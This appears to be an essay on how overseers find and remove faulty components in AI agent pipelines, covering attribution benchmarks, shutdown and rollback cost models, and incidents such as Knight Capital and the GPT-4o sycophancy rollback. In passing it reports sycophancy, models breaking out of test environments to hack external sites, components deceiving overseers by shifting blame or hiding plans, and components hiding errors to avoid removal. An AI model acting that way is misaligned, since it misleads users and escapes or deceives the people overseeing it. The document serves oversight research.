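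One of the travel runs shows how an error survives that long. The component responsible for accommodation recorded nightly prices as totals for a two-night stay. The planning steps used these figures, and the checks that followed did not catch the error. A later step corrected the budget for food and activities but left the lodging total wrong. Someone reading the log backwards would find that correction well before the lodging mistake.

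Using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing methods found the right step in only 2.8 to 13.2 per cent of these runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues then built their own method, RCTA. It summarises the log in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and checks whether the instructions behind each step already contained the error. With the same model, RCTA found the right step in 24.1 per cent of runs and the right component in 51.1 per cent.

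The second figure is less impressive than it looks. Always naming the component that is most often at fault in that kind of task scores 40.3 per cent, without reading any logs. That score is slightly inflated because the rule takes its frequencies from the test set itself. All five existing methods scored below 28 per cent at identifying the component, so on this benchmark an engineer would have done better using a tally of past failures than any of them.

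A second method, presented in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), has similar accuracy. It works backwards from the final result, following the points where one component passes work to another and the numbers or phrases that recur between steps. The model then reads a shortened record of the steps it finds. On the 1,140 runs, CoLFA found the right component in 51.6 or 52.3 per cent of cases and the right step in 21.8 or 23.6 per cent, depending on the model. Its answers were off by 35 steps on average. Luo and colleagues reran eight earlier methods on the same runs, and the best of them found the right step in 21.8 per cent. They did not rerun RCTA, and they used different models, so it isn't clear whether CoLFA or RCTA is better.

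CoLFA's shortcut also limits its accuracy. In runs with several components, it keeps about half of the steps for close examination, and these include the decisive step 78.9 per cent of the time. In the other fifth of cases, the model cannot give the right answer because the decisive step has been left out.

Accuracy falls as runs get longer, more for some methods than for others. Zhang, Feng and colleagues sorted their runs into five groups by length and counted how often each method found the right step.

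| Steps in the run | Model reads the whole log at once (%) | RCTA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 21.4 | 34.8 |
| 64–129 | 6.2 | 18.5 |
| 130–172 | 2.8 | 21.2 |
| 173–220 | 0.9 | 18.6 |
| 221–728 | 1.9 | 23.6 |

Accuracy falls almost to zero on longer runs for a model that reads everything at once. RCTA drops after the shortest group and then stays at about a fifth. The groups contain different mixtures of tasks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of length. Within a single kind of task, accuracy did not consistently fall when the error came more steps before the end of the run.

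*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poor results on long runs to methods that rely too heavily on the model's own reasoning. A control experiment in *CoLFA* suggests that the wording of the prompt matters at least as much. With the original 2025 prompt, which includes the whole log, the two models tested found the right step in 1.4 and 1.1 per cent of the long runs. When Luo and colleagues still gave the same models the full text of every decision, but wrote more careful instructions and ruled out tool outputs as answers, the scores rose to 17.9 and 19.3 per cent. Length alone therefore can't explain most of the original prompt's drop in accuracy on long runs.

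### Newer models

Stronger models have improved accuracy more in finding the faulty step than in finding the faulty component. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA finds the right component in 69.6 per cent of the Who&When failures and the right step in 46.2 per cent. The best figures in 2025 were 53.5 per cent for the component and 14.2 per cent for the step. The comparison favours the newer result because Luo and colleagues gave the model the right answer to each question, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged over runs with and without it. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of its labels.

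Current models do far better than those of 2025, even without a special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5 received only the log and a question. On the short runs of Who&When, it found the right component in 66.7 per cent of cases and the right step in 50.8 per cent. On Magentic-One's runs, it found the component in 82.1 per cent of cases and the step in 35.7 per cent. All the scores on Magentic-One's runs are multiples of 1/28, so the test probably used only 28 of them. If so, a single run would shift the result by 3.6 points.

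On these longer runs, the small open models found the right step in at most 11 per cent of cases and the large commercial models in 25 to 39 per cent, which seems more than the modest advantage Zheng and colleagues describe. A better model seems to help less on the long runs of LongRCA, though. In a sample of 200, RCTA found the right step in 27.0 per cent of cases with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5 with Kimi K3.

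In the same sample, RCTA with GPT-5.6 Sol named the right component in 64.5 per cent of the runs, but it also came within five steps of the error in only 38.0 per cent. So in about two out of five runs where it named the right component, it pointed to a place in the log more than five steps from the error. An engineer who checked the log there might find nothing wrong and clear the faulty component.

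Much of the current research tries to separate the origin of an error from its symptoms. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace two patterns through the log: cascades, in which each component builds on the previous one's mistake, and loops, in which components keep attempting the same subtask without progress. They then use a language model to judge whether repairing each suspected step would have rescued the run. They report step scores 3.45 and 4.40 points above the previous best on the two parts of Who&When. The repairs are hypothetical, since the pipeline isn't rerun to check the model's judgments.

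The model that reads the log may also have information that its answer leaves out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the intermediate numbers that small open models compute while reading a log. With one of these models, Qwen 7B, the best prompt found the right step in 14.3 per cent of the short runs, and the classifier found it in 47.6 per cent. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that such numbers distinguish decisive steps from the rest only to a limited extent. Overseers who use a language model to investigate an opaque component are relying on another opaque component, and its answer can omit information that would have identified the fault.

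### When the experts disagree

All these scores are measured against human labels, and people often disagree about what the label should be. LongRCA's annotators were 22 computer science graduate students. When two of them labelled the same run independently, they agreed on the component 66.1 per cent of the time and on the exact step 40.3 per cent. In 38.1 per cent of pairs, their chosen steps were more than 20 apart. Two experts then settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of the 1,200 runs reviewed, some because they were still ambiguous. By that standard, a method that matches the final component label half the time is not so far behind a trained person.

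The annotators of TraceElephant agreed more often. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on the faulty component and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had complete records and a rule for cases where a later component was supposed to catch the error, and either may have helped.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that such disagreement is often legitimate. Three specialists, hired after interviews and trial tasks, examined 289 logs from 121 system configurations. Each worked alone and judged every step, giving a reason and describing what the component should have done instead. In up to about 60 per cent of cases, they disagreed about which step caused the failure. In one example, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first and so counts an early attempt to write code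 as the error. Another thinks that starting with code is fine and puts the error later. Both attributions are valid if both strategies could have worked.

Yeonjun In and colleagues conclude that scores in earlier studies were low largely because the benchmarks counted reasonable answers as wrong. When they asked language models the same question several times, the answers included many of the different attributions that specialists had made, and the models' reasons matched the specialists' too.

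This is probably right in part. If two people agree on the exact step only 40 per cent of the time, no method can score close to 100 per cent. But allowing several attempts also gives a model more chances to match one of several acceptable answers. Scores for identifying the step on the old single-answer test have also more than tripled since 2025, although the labels have not changed, so weak models and crude prompts must also have kept earlier scores low.

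Learning that several answers are valid doesn't help much with removal, because the engineer at the shop would have a list of components that could defensibly be blamed and would still have to decide which to replace. A ranking could make the list more useful. The one used by In and colleagues orders the steps by how many specialists marked them, so the steps everybody considers wrong come first. An engineer could start with those, and treat a component that only one specialist blames as a question about how the pipeline should work.

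### What the tests leave out

These experiments give limited support to the premise that opacity slows the search for a fault. They test the effect of missing records, but none compares an opaque component with one whose reasons overseers can read, so they don't measure how much opacity reduces accuracy. Zheng and colleagues do look inside a model, but that model is investigating the failure, not the component under investigation. In TraceElephant, a third of the faulty components are misidentified even with complete records. That is consistent with the premise, but the runs may simply be complicated.

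Most of the failures are wrong answers, broken code or unsatisfactory travel plans. A harmful run can look different, because the pipeline may follow its instructions exactly and still injure someone not involved in the task. In the mild example of the merged accounts, the request to remove duplicates succeeded by a simple count because fewer accounts remained.

The components in these benchmarks were also not deceptive, so their logs were accurate apart from ordinary mistakes. A method that follows handoffs and repeated phrases depends on such logs. A deceptive component could shift the blame by citing a message from a component that was not at fault, as in Du and Chen's attack, or it could leave its actual plan out of its messages. Accuracy would presumably be lower against such a component, but these benchmarks do not measure it.

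In other respects the tests are harder than real life. The model gets one failed run of an unfamiliar system. A company can compare hundreds of runs, ask the people who built the pipeline, and notice if the failures began the day it installed a new coder. It can also try a repair and see whether the failures stop, whereas Luo and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether their attributions lead to effective repairs. A good engineer with a month of logs might well beat every score above, if the recovery window is long enough.

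### Three faults at once in a live service

That advantage shrinks when several faults are present together. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes such a case. On 5 August, a routing fault began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model, at first about 0.8 per cent, to servers configured for much longer inputs. Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other interfered with how the model chose its next word by exposing a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips.

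On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the routing fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, a month after the fault began.

The overlapping faults were hard to diagnose because each produced different symptoms, at different rates, on different hardware. Together, the complaints looked like random deterioration rather than the result of any one change. When they rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with an ordinary traffic adjustment. Anthropic's own tests missed much of what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The compiler bug was especially hard to find because the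 same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

All three faults were in ordinary software and its configuration, which engineers can read line by line. The search was slow even though no opaque component had caused the faults. If Anthropic had responded to the complaints by replacing the model, the most obvious suspect, with an identical copy, all three faults would have remained.

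## Removing components without knowing which is at fault

Overseers may not need to find the faulty component before they act. The shop's engineer could switch off all five components, or restore last week's version of the whole pipeline, and look for the cause after the accounts have stopped merging. This is probably the best reply to the argument against relying on removal. If it works, the low accuracy of attribution matters much less, because the engineer can search for days without further harm.

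An engineer who doesn't know which component caused a failure can remove the most likely one, replace the components one at a time, shut down the whole pipeline, or roll it back to an earlier version.

### The likeliest suspect or the whole pipeline

To remove a suspected component, an engineer only needs to judge which one is most likely at fault and have a replacement for it. The rest of the pipeline keeps working, so an engineer under pressure will often try this first. If the guess is wrong, the harm continues, and the engineer may not notice for a while.

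Let p be the probability that taking out the suspect would stop the harm. An hour of harm costs H, and an hour with the whole pipeline off costs S. If the engineer removes the suspect, the harm continues with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of an hour is (1 − p)H. If the engineer stops everything, an hour costs S for certain. Stopping everything is therefore better when

S < (1 − p)H

With p = 0.6, the threshold is 40 per cent of H. If the merging costs the shop £1,000 an hour, the engineer should stop the whole pipeline whenever an hour's outage costs less than £400. A p of 0.6 is fairly optimistic, since the best automated methods identify the right component only about half the time on long runs. In a double error, p is 0 for every component, because removing just one doesn't stop the harm.

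The calculation assumes that both measures last equally long, that removing the suspect costs nothing in itself, and that the harm is reversible, since otherwise H could not be a price. The result depends heavily on the durations. Suppose the shop would stay shut for 24 hours while the engineer investigates, but the engineer would notice and correct a wrong guess within two. Stopping everything then costs 24S, while acting on the guess has an expected cost of 0.4 × 2H, so stopping everything is better only if S is below about 3 per cent of H.

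The engineer can also stop the pipeline briefly and read the logs before choosing which component to remove. Let S be the loss from an hour of outage and H the loss from an hour of harm. Suppose the fault will come to light within 24 hours regardless, so that removing the suspect at once has an expected loss of 0.4 × 24H, or 9.6H. If six hours of reading logs with the pipeline off would raise p, the probability of picking the faulty component, from 0.6 to 0.9, the expected loss becomes 6S + 0.1 × 18H, or 6S + 1.8H. This is less than 9.6H whenever S is below 1.3H, so a short stop can be worthwhile even when an hour of outage is worse than an hour of harm. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the logs being that useful.

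### Replacements with the same fault

Removing the right component doesn't help if its replacement has the same fault. Let q be the probability that it does. Removal then works with probability p(1 − q), and stopping everything is better when S is less than (1 − p(1 − q))H. Suppose the old and new coders come from the same model and q is 0.5. If the suspicion p is 0.6, removal works with probability 0.3, and the threshold for S rises from 40 to 70 per cent of H.

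| Probability that the suspect is guilty (p) | Threshold for S if q = 0 | If q = 0.5 | If q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% of H | 85% of H | 94% of H |
| 0.6 | 40% of H | 70% of H | 88% of H |
| 0.9 | 10% of H | 55% of H | 82% of H |

An engineer who is 90 per cent sure which component is at fault, but can only replace it with a near-copy, is worse off than one who is 60 per cent sure and has a substantially different replacement.

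The 60 per cent agreement on wrong answers that Reid and colleagues cite gives some idea of how large q might be. The figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) and covers 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, where random choice would give 33 per cent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, agreement was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

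These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not q. If a new coder fails on half the tasks where the old one failed, and makes the same mistake in 60 per cent of those failures, q is 0.3. Two models are also more likely to agree on a wrong answer when there are only three to choose from than when they write a program.

A company might lower q by measuring how different two models are before it needs the second one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them by compression. If C(x) is the length of text x after compression, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between x and y is

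NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Two texts that share many patterns compress well together, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou then shuffled each answer to estimate how much of the distance comes only from which characters appear, and subtracted that part.

Tieman and Markou tested the same models on ten separate benchmarks and measured how far each pair's agreement on wrong answers exceeded chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The excess was 0.167 for the most similar models and 0.086 for the most different. When they sorted the pairs by the meaning of their answers instead, the two figures were almost the same (0.141 and 0.139). The link between similarity and shared errors is modest, and nobody has yet used the measure to choose a replacement and checked whether the fault went away. They also tested the models without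 instructions, memory or tools, which they say a full comparison would include. A company that gives a new coder the old coder's instructions and notes may pass on the fault too.

### Knight Capital

Removing the wrong component can also make the harm worse, as happened in 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Knight's software was ordinary code that its engineers could read. The times and sums come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

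Knight used a program called SMARS, running on eight servers, to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. From 27 July, its technicians installed new code for a trading programme that was to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. It reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched the function on. One technician failed to install the new code on the eighth server, and nobody checked. On that server the flag would still start Power Peg, which no longer worked properly because Knight had moved the counter it used to detect when an order was complete. Knight had made that change in 2005 without retesting the function.

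When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending small orders for purchases and sales that were already complete. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account collected positions from several sources. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders, and SMARS kept trading while the technology team searched for the source.

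In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million. The SEC doesn't say when the team removed the new code or how much of the loss the removal caused.

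The new code was a reasonable suspect, since the trouble began on the day it came into use. But removing it was only a partial rollback, because the team restored the old software while the flag kept its new meaning. The old software was safe only while nobody sent it that flag. Staff had already received a better clue. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent them 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff didn't generally read such messages, and nobody used them in the search.

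Knight's loss averaged about $613 million an hour (H). If the team was 60 per cent sure of its suspect (p = 0.6), disconnecting SMARS would have been better unless an hour off the market cost more than $245 million. At 95 per cent, disconnecting first would still have been better if the hour cost less than about $31 million. These figures leave out the chance that removing the wrong component adds to the harm. If doing so multiplies the harm by m, the threshold becomes (1 − p)mH. With p = 0.6 and m = 2.5, the threshold equals H, so stopping everything is better whenever the outage costs less than the original harm.

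Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, although one of its trading groups had controls that automatically shut down some strategies when they exceeded set profit and loss limits. The SEC (2013) concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

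### Replacing components in turn

The engineer can replace the components one after another until the harm stops. This requires a replacement for each component and a quick, reliable way to tell whether each change worked. The method is fast if the fault shows up on every job. If five components are equally likely to be at fault, the engineer needs three replacements on average. If the first one replaced has a 0.6 probability of being at fault and each of the others has 0.1, the average is two.

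Rare faults are much harder to test for. Suppose that one change in 500 goes live with the error, as in the earlier example of a careless coder and an imperfect reviewer. After each replacement, the engineer has to see about 1,500 changes without the error before there is less than a 5 per cent chance that the fault is still there and simply hasn't shown itself:

(499/500)^1,500 ≈ 0.05

A shop that installs ten changes a day would need five months to get through the 1,500 changes required for each component. The engineer could instead run those changes on a test copy of the shop, if the fault also appears there.

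The engineer should leave each replacement in place while trying the next, because two components may be at fault. But the shop may then end up with five new components that don't share the old ones' unwritten conventions, and still not know what was wrong.

Replacing a component changes a live system, and hurried changes can themselves cause failures. In November 2026, outages hit US banks and the internal network of the National Security Agency, among others. According to Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, IT teams were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found, and some of the fixes made systems fail. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, quotes a congressional official who blamed the attempt to install many fixes at once, "more than the system was designed for". This explanation is early, and the changes were security fixes rather than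 replacements for AI components, but the outages are still evidence against assuming that a suspected component can be removed without risk.

### Stopping everything

A full shutdown works whichever component is at fault, and also for double errors and failures with no faulty component. It requires a switch that reaches every running copy and someone with the authority to use it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a shutdown plan must specify how other systems will respond and which functions must continue by independent means.

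The company then has to decide when to start again. If the engineer turns the same five components back on without changing anything, the accounts may start merging again. OpenAI faced this decision twice in 2026, although both times it had stopped research rather than a service customers relied on. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a partial halt, in which the largest planned runs stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI later wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

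OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company promised to resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

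Overseers can therefore attack the whole system, repair what breaks and restart it, without first agreeing on which component was at fault. This suits a laboratory that can spare 11 days. It depends on the attackers thinking of the right attacks, just as the shop's engineer would have to think of testing customers who share a name and a postcode.

### Going back to GPT-4o's earlier version

Rollback avoids most of the outage, because an older version runs while engineers look for the cause. A well-known recent example is the rollback of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

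OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched the early signs for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

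In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the failure on too much attention to short-term feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates this account to 29 April. On 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. A new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably helped to weaken the main signal that kept flattery in check. Memory seemed to worsen the flattery in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. The company called this an early assessment and was still investigating.

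OpenAI had restored the old version before it knew which changes were responsible, and the rollback would have worked whichever account was right. This supports the objection, with the reservation that nobody doubted which component was at fault. The shop's engineer, who doesn't know which component is at fault, would have to restore all five to be equally safe.

The circumstances were also favourable, because the trouble began with one recent update and the previous version, which millions of people had already used, was ready. Choosing a version to restore is harder when faults begin on different dates. In Anthropic's case of three overlapping faults, restoring everything to its state on 24 August 2025 would have removed two of them but kept the routing fault, which had begun on 5 August. Knight's experience shows that the old version must also still work with everything around it.

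Rollback also discards good changes along with bad ones. OpenAI temporarily lost its work on memory and fresher data, and had to find out what had gone wrong before it could safely try again. It had no deadline for this, but the rollback didn't undo the conversations people had already had with the flattering version.

### The comparison with dismissing employees

Managers can't read their employees' reasons and often aren't sure who caused a failure, yet companies have long relied on the power to dismiss people. Dismissal works as well as it does partly because people act slowly, leave records, fear losing their jobs and differ from one another. AI components may not share these traits, so it may be fair to ask more of them.

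An employee who merges accounts by hand might get through a few dozen in a morning, and colleagues nearby may notice a mistake. A component could work through the whole database in that time. A company can slow components down by capping how many records they may change, but it then gives up some of the speed it wanted.

Of the methods for investigating employees, keeping records carries over best to AI components. A company can keep every message that its components exchange. It can also restart a component from the same saved state and give it the same task with small variations, which no manager can do with an employee. Questioning carries over less well. Managers can compare an employee's answers with what others remember, but a component's account of its reasons may have little to do with the real ones.

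Dismissal is partly a form of prior control, because people who are never dismissed still take care to avoid it. A component that keeps nothing from one job to the next has no future job to protect, so the threat of removal gives it no reason to take care. Training can penalise mistakes, but it changes the component's behaviour in advance, not through the threat of removal. A component that did act to avoid removal might learn to hide its errors, as some employees do. The threat should work better on suppliers, because they could lose customers.

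A new employee usually has a different education and different habits from the last one, but AI models differ less from one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research, using different questions, typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 among human forecasters. Drexler's competing components would be closer to a human workforce if companies could find models that differed enough. Similarity does help with corrections, because a supplier can correct every copy of a model, whereas dismissing one careless clerk doesn't make the others more careful.

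Companies use controls beforehand, as well as the threat of dismissal, when a mistake could ruin them. A bank can dismiss a new clerk at any time, but it still requires a second signature before the clerk can send a very large payment.

### When ignorance is affordable

Overseers don't need to know which component is at fault if the harm is reversible and stopping the pipeline, or going back to a sound version, would do less damage than they would expect from a wrong guess. The shop would meet these conditions if it could separate the merged records and go a week without software changes. Most of these conditions have to be arranged before the failure, since nobody can save last month's version afterwards.

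The cost of stopping, S, also tends to rise as a company comes to depend on its pipeline. In the first year, the shop's programmers could still make urgent changes by hand. A few years later they may have left, or forgotten how the software works. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping S down with independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over.

A second AI supplier may be a weaker fallback than it appears. On 3 September 2026, users reported trouble with Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini (Lyon, 2026, *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*). A company that had planned to switch from one to another might have found both unavailable.

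If p is 0.6, the engineer should stop everything when S is 10 per cent of H, but remove only the suspected component if growing dependence raises S to 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, even a blind guess among five components, with p = 0.2, has an expected loss no greater than stopping everything, although the harm continues four times out of five. The shop could once take its time identifying the faulty component, but now it needs a good idea of which one it is while the accounts are still merging.

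## The delay between an action and its detection

Stopping the whole pipeline spares overseers the search for the faulty component, but somebody still has to notice that something is wrong. Removing a single component comes in time only if

T_detect + T_attribute + T_remove < W

T_detect is the detection delay, the time from the harmful action until overseers know that something is wrong. T_attribute is the time they need to find the component responsible, and T_remove is the time they need to switch it off or replace it. W is the recovery window.

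### A two-minute switch and seven days of backups

Suppose the shop copies its customer database every night and overwrites each copy after seven days. A faulty change goes live early one Monday, just after the nightly copy, and merges strangers' accounts within minutes. The complaints take five days to reach the engineer. Tracing the fault takes another day, and switching off the coder takes two minutes. That leaves almost a day to restore the records from the last clean copy before the shop overwrites it.

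If tracing the fault takes three days instead of one, the total is eight days, and the shop has already overwritten that copy. A faster switch would not prevent this. Even in the successful case, the switch takes only about 0.02 per cent of the time, though it is probably the easiest of the three steps to test and to show to a customer or a regulator.

The engineer could gain time by freezing the backups at the first complaint, but only if the complaint arrives within the week. For an action with no recovery window, W is zero and no response is fast enough to undo it.

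When a fault does harm gradually, each harmful action has its own deadline for recovery. If the fault merges a few customer accounts every day and backups are kept for a week, the last clean copy of an account merged on Monday expires the following Monday, but an account merged on Thursday can be restored until the following Thursday. An engineer who finishes removing the fault on the eighth day can therefore still save part of the data, although Monday's accounts are lost.

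### When the delay varies

Nobody knows beforehand that customers will complain after exactly five days. Suppose that the shop keeps its copies for only 24 hours, and that attribution and removal together take six. Somebody then has to notice the fault within 18 hours. If the chance of noticing is the same in every hour, and the average delay is 12 hours, the probability that removal comes in time is

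1 − e^(−18/12) = 1 − e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.78

The company would lose the data in 22 per cent of cases. A manager who checked only the averages would miss this risk, because 12 hours plus six is well below 24.

| Change to the system | Removal in time (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 78 |
| The switch works instantly | 78 |
| Attribution and removal take three hours | 83 |
| Attribution and removal take no time | 86 |
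| The average detection delay falls to six hours | 95 |
| The shop keeps its copies for two days | 97 |

In this case, noticing the fault twice as fast helps more than attributing it perfectly. Keeping backups for longer helps most and may require only some extra disk space at the shop, but it works only for harm that a backup can repair.

Assuming an equal chance of detection in every hour is also optimistic, because some faults are much harder to detect than others. Suppose nine faults in ten take four hours to detect on average, and the rest take 84 hours. The overall average is still 12 hours, and removal now comes in time for 91 per cent of all faults, but for only 19 per cent of the slow-to-detect ones. A good overall record can therefore hide how little protection removal gives against the faults that are hardest to detect.

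### The time limit for cars

Engineers who design cars work to a similar limit. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a fault tolerant time interval. It is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, as Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues explain in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024). In the form given in *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the rule is

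detection interval + reaction interval < fault tolerant time interval

The reaction interval ends when the vehicle has put itself into a safe state.

The time limit for a car's safety response runs from the fault to the hazard, so a car that meets it has reacted before anybody is in danger. The recovery window starts later, once a harmful action has taken place. The car's limit also doesn't count attribution as a separate step. If designers have decided in advance which safe state a warning calls for, the car can enter that state without first finding the original cause. Because the limit is based on the minimum time between fault and hazard, reacting in time in 78 per cent of cases would not be enough.

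Carmakers find it hard to measure the time limit for handling a fault. Jones and colleagues report that engineers can record exactly when a fault begins but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. They propose scoring the hazard from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed, acceleration and visibility. The hazard would count as beginning when the score crosses a chosen threshold, and the shortest interval between fault and hazard found in tests would become the limit. Dividing up this time is also difficult. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that the standard calls for it but offers very little guidance on how to do it.

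Estimating W is harder for the shop, because nobody has a comparable score for how hard it is to separate two merged customer records. An engineer could estimate W by merging test accounts, adding a week of orders and refunds, and timing the repair, but few companies are likely to have tried this before their first failure.

*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* explains that a function distributed over many components reacts to faults more slowly, because each component adds a delay. A central computer is faster but creates a single point of failure, so it needs spare hardware and software. A pipeline of five components has the same trade-off, and a warning from one component may also mean little without the messages from the other four.

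The reaction itself can be very fast. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) applies the same intervals to cyberattacks on cars. In its measurements, rearranging the car's software containers, one part of the automatic response, took at most 1.71 seconds. When the reaction takes only seconds, nearly all the delay comes from detection and, if overseers need it, attribution.

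### Recognising a fault before the harm

Adding up delays assumes that overseers will eventually recognise the fault. Their ability to do so depends on what they can observe, and control engineers have a precise theory of this. Meera Sampath and colleagues published its central definition in 1995. In *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (2018), Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis trace the work to problems at Ford and at Johnson Controls, a maker of heating and ventilation systems. Both companies wanted to find faulty parts while the equipment was running. There were few sensors, and parts in heating systems were often hard to reach, so engineers had to infer hidden faults from limited data.

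The theory describes a system as an automaton, a set of states with events that move the system from one state to another. Overseers can observe some events but not others, and a fault, such as a valve that sticks, is an unobservable event. The fault is diagnosable if overseers can always detect it with certainty within a fixed number of later events. More exactly, there must be a number n with the following property:

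If at least n events follow the fault in a run, every run that looks the same also contains the fault.

As long as a fault-free run would have produced the same observations, overseers can suspect a fault but can't be sure of it.

A fixed limit on detection delay doesn't help if the harm comes sooner. *Safe diagnosability of discrete event systems* (Paoli and Lafortune, 2003) therefore adds the requirement that detection come before the system carries out a forbidden sequence of events. Paoli and Lafortune studied this property, safe diagnosability, further in *Safe diagnosability for fault-tolerant supervision of discrete-event systems* (2005).

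A simplified version of the shop shows the difference. The coder writes either a sound rule or a faulty one that matches customers by name and postcode, and nobody can see the fault. The engineer can see the deployer install the change. If the rule is faulty, it then merges the accounts of strangers, which the engineer can't see. Customers complain only after the shop has overwritten its last clean backup. For simplicity, assume that they always complain about a faulty change and never about a sound one.

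| Run | Events in order | What the engineer sees | What the engineer sees with one more sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | install, overwrite, quiet days | install, overwrite, quiet days | install, overwrite, quiet days |
| Faulty | mistake, install, merge, overwrite, complaint | install, overwrite, complaint | install, merge, overwrite, complaint |

The mistake is diagnosable, because a complaint always follows it within four events and never occurs in a sound run. It is not safely diagnosable, because the forbidden sequence, a mistake followed by the overwriting of the last clean backup, can finish before the complaint arrives. Until then, the faulty run looks exactly like a sound one.

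Now the company adds a check that reports whenever two merged accounts have different dates of birth. In this small example, the check lets the engineer see "install, merge" before the overwriting begins. No sound run produces that sequence, so the mistake is now safely diagnosable. The coder is as opaque as before, since the company can observe one more of its effects but has learned nothing about its reasons.

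### One event away from harm

Qiu and Kumar (2005), in *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures*, studied systems with several monitors that each see only some events and don't communicate. Each fault must be recognised by at least one monitor before the system becomes unsafe. They proved that this is possible exactly when some monitor detects each fault within a fixed number of events and, whenever one more event could make the system unsafe, some monitor has already detected the fault. At that point the permitted delay is zero, because the harmful event may come before any further observation.

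In the shop, this point comes after the merging and before the overwriting. Without the extra sensor, the engineer has seen only an installation, so the condition is not met.

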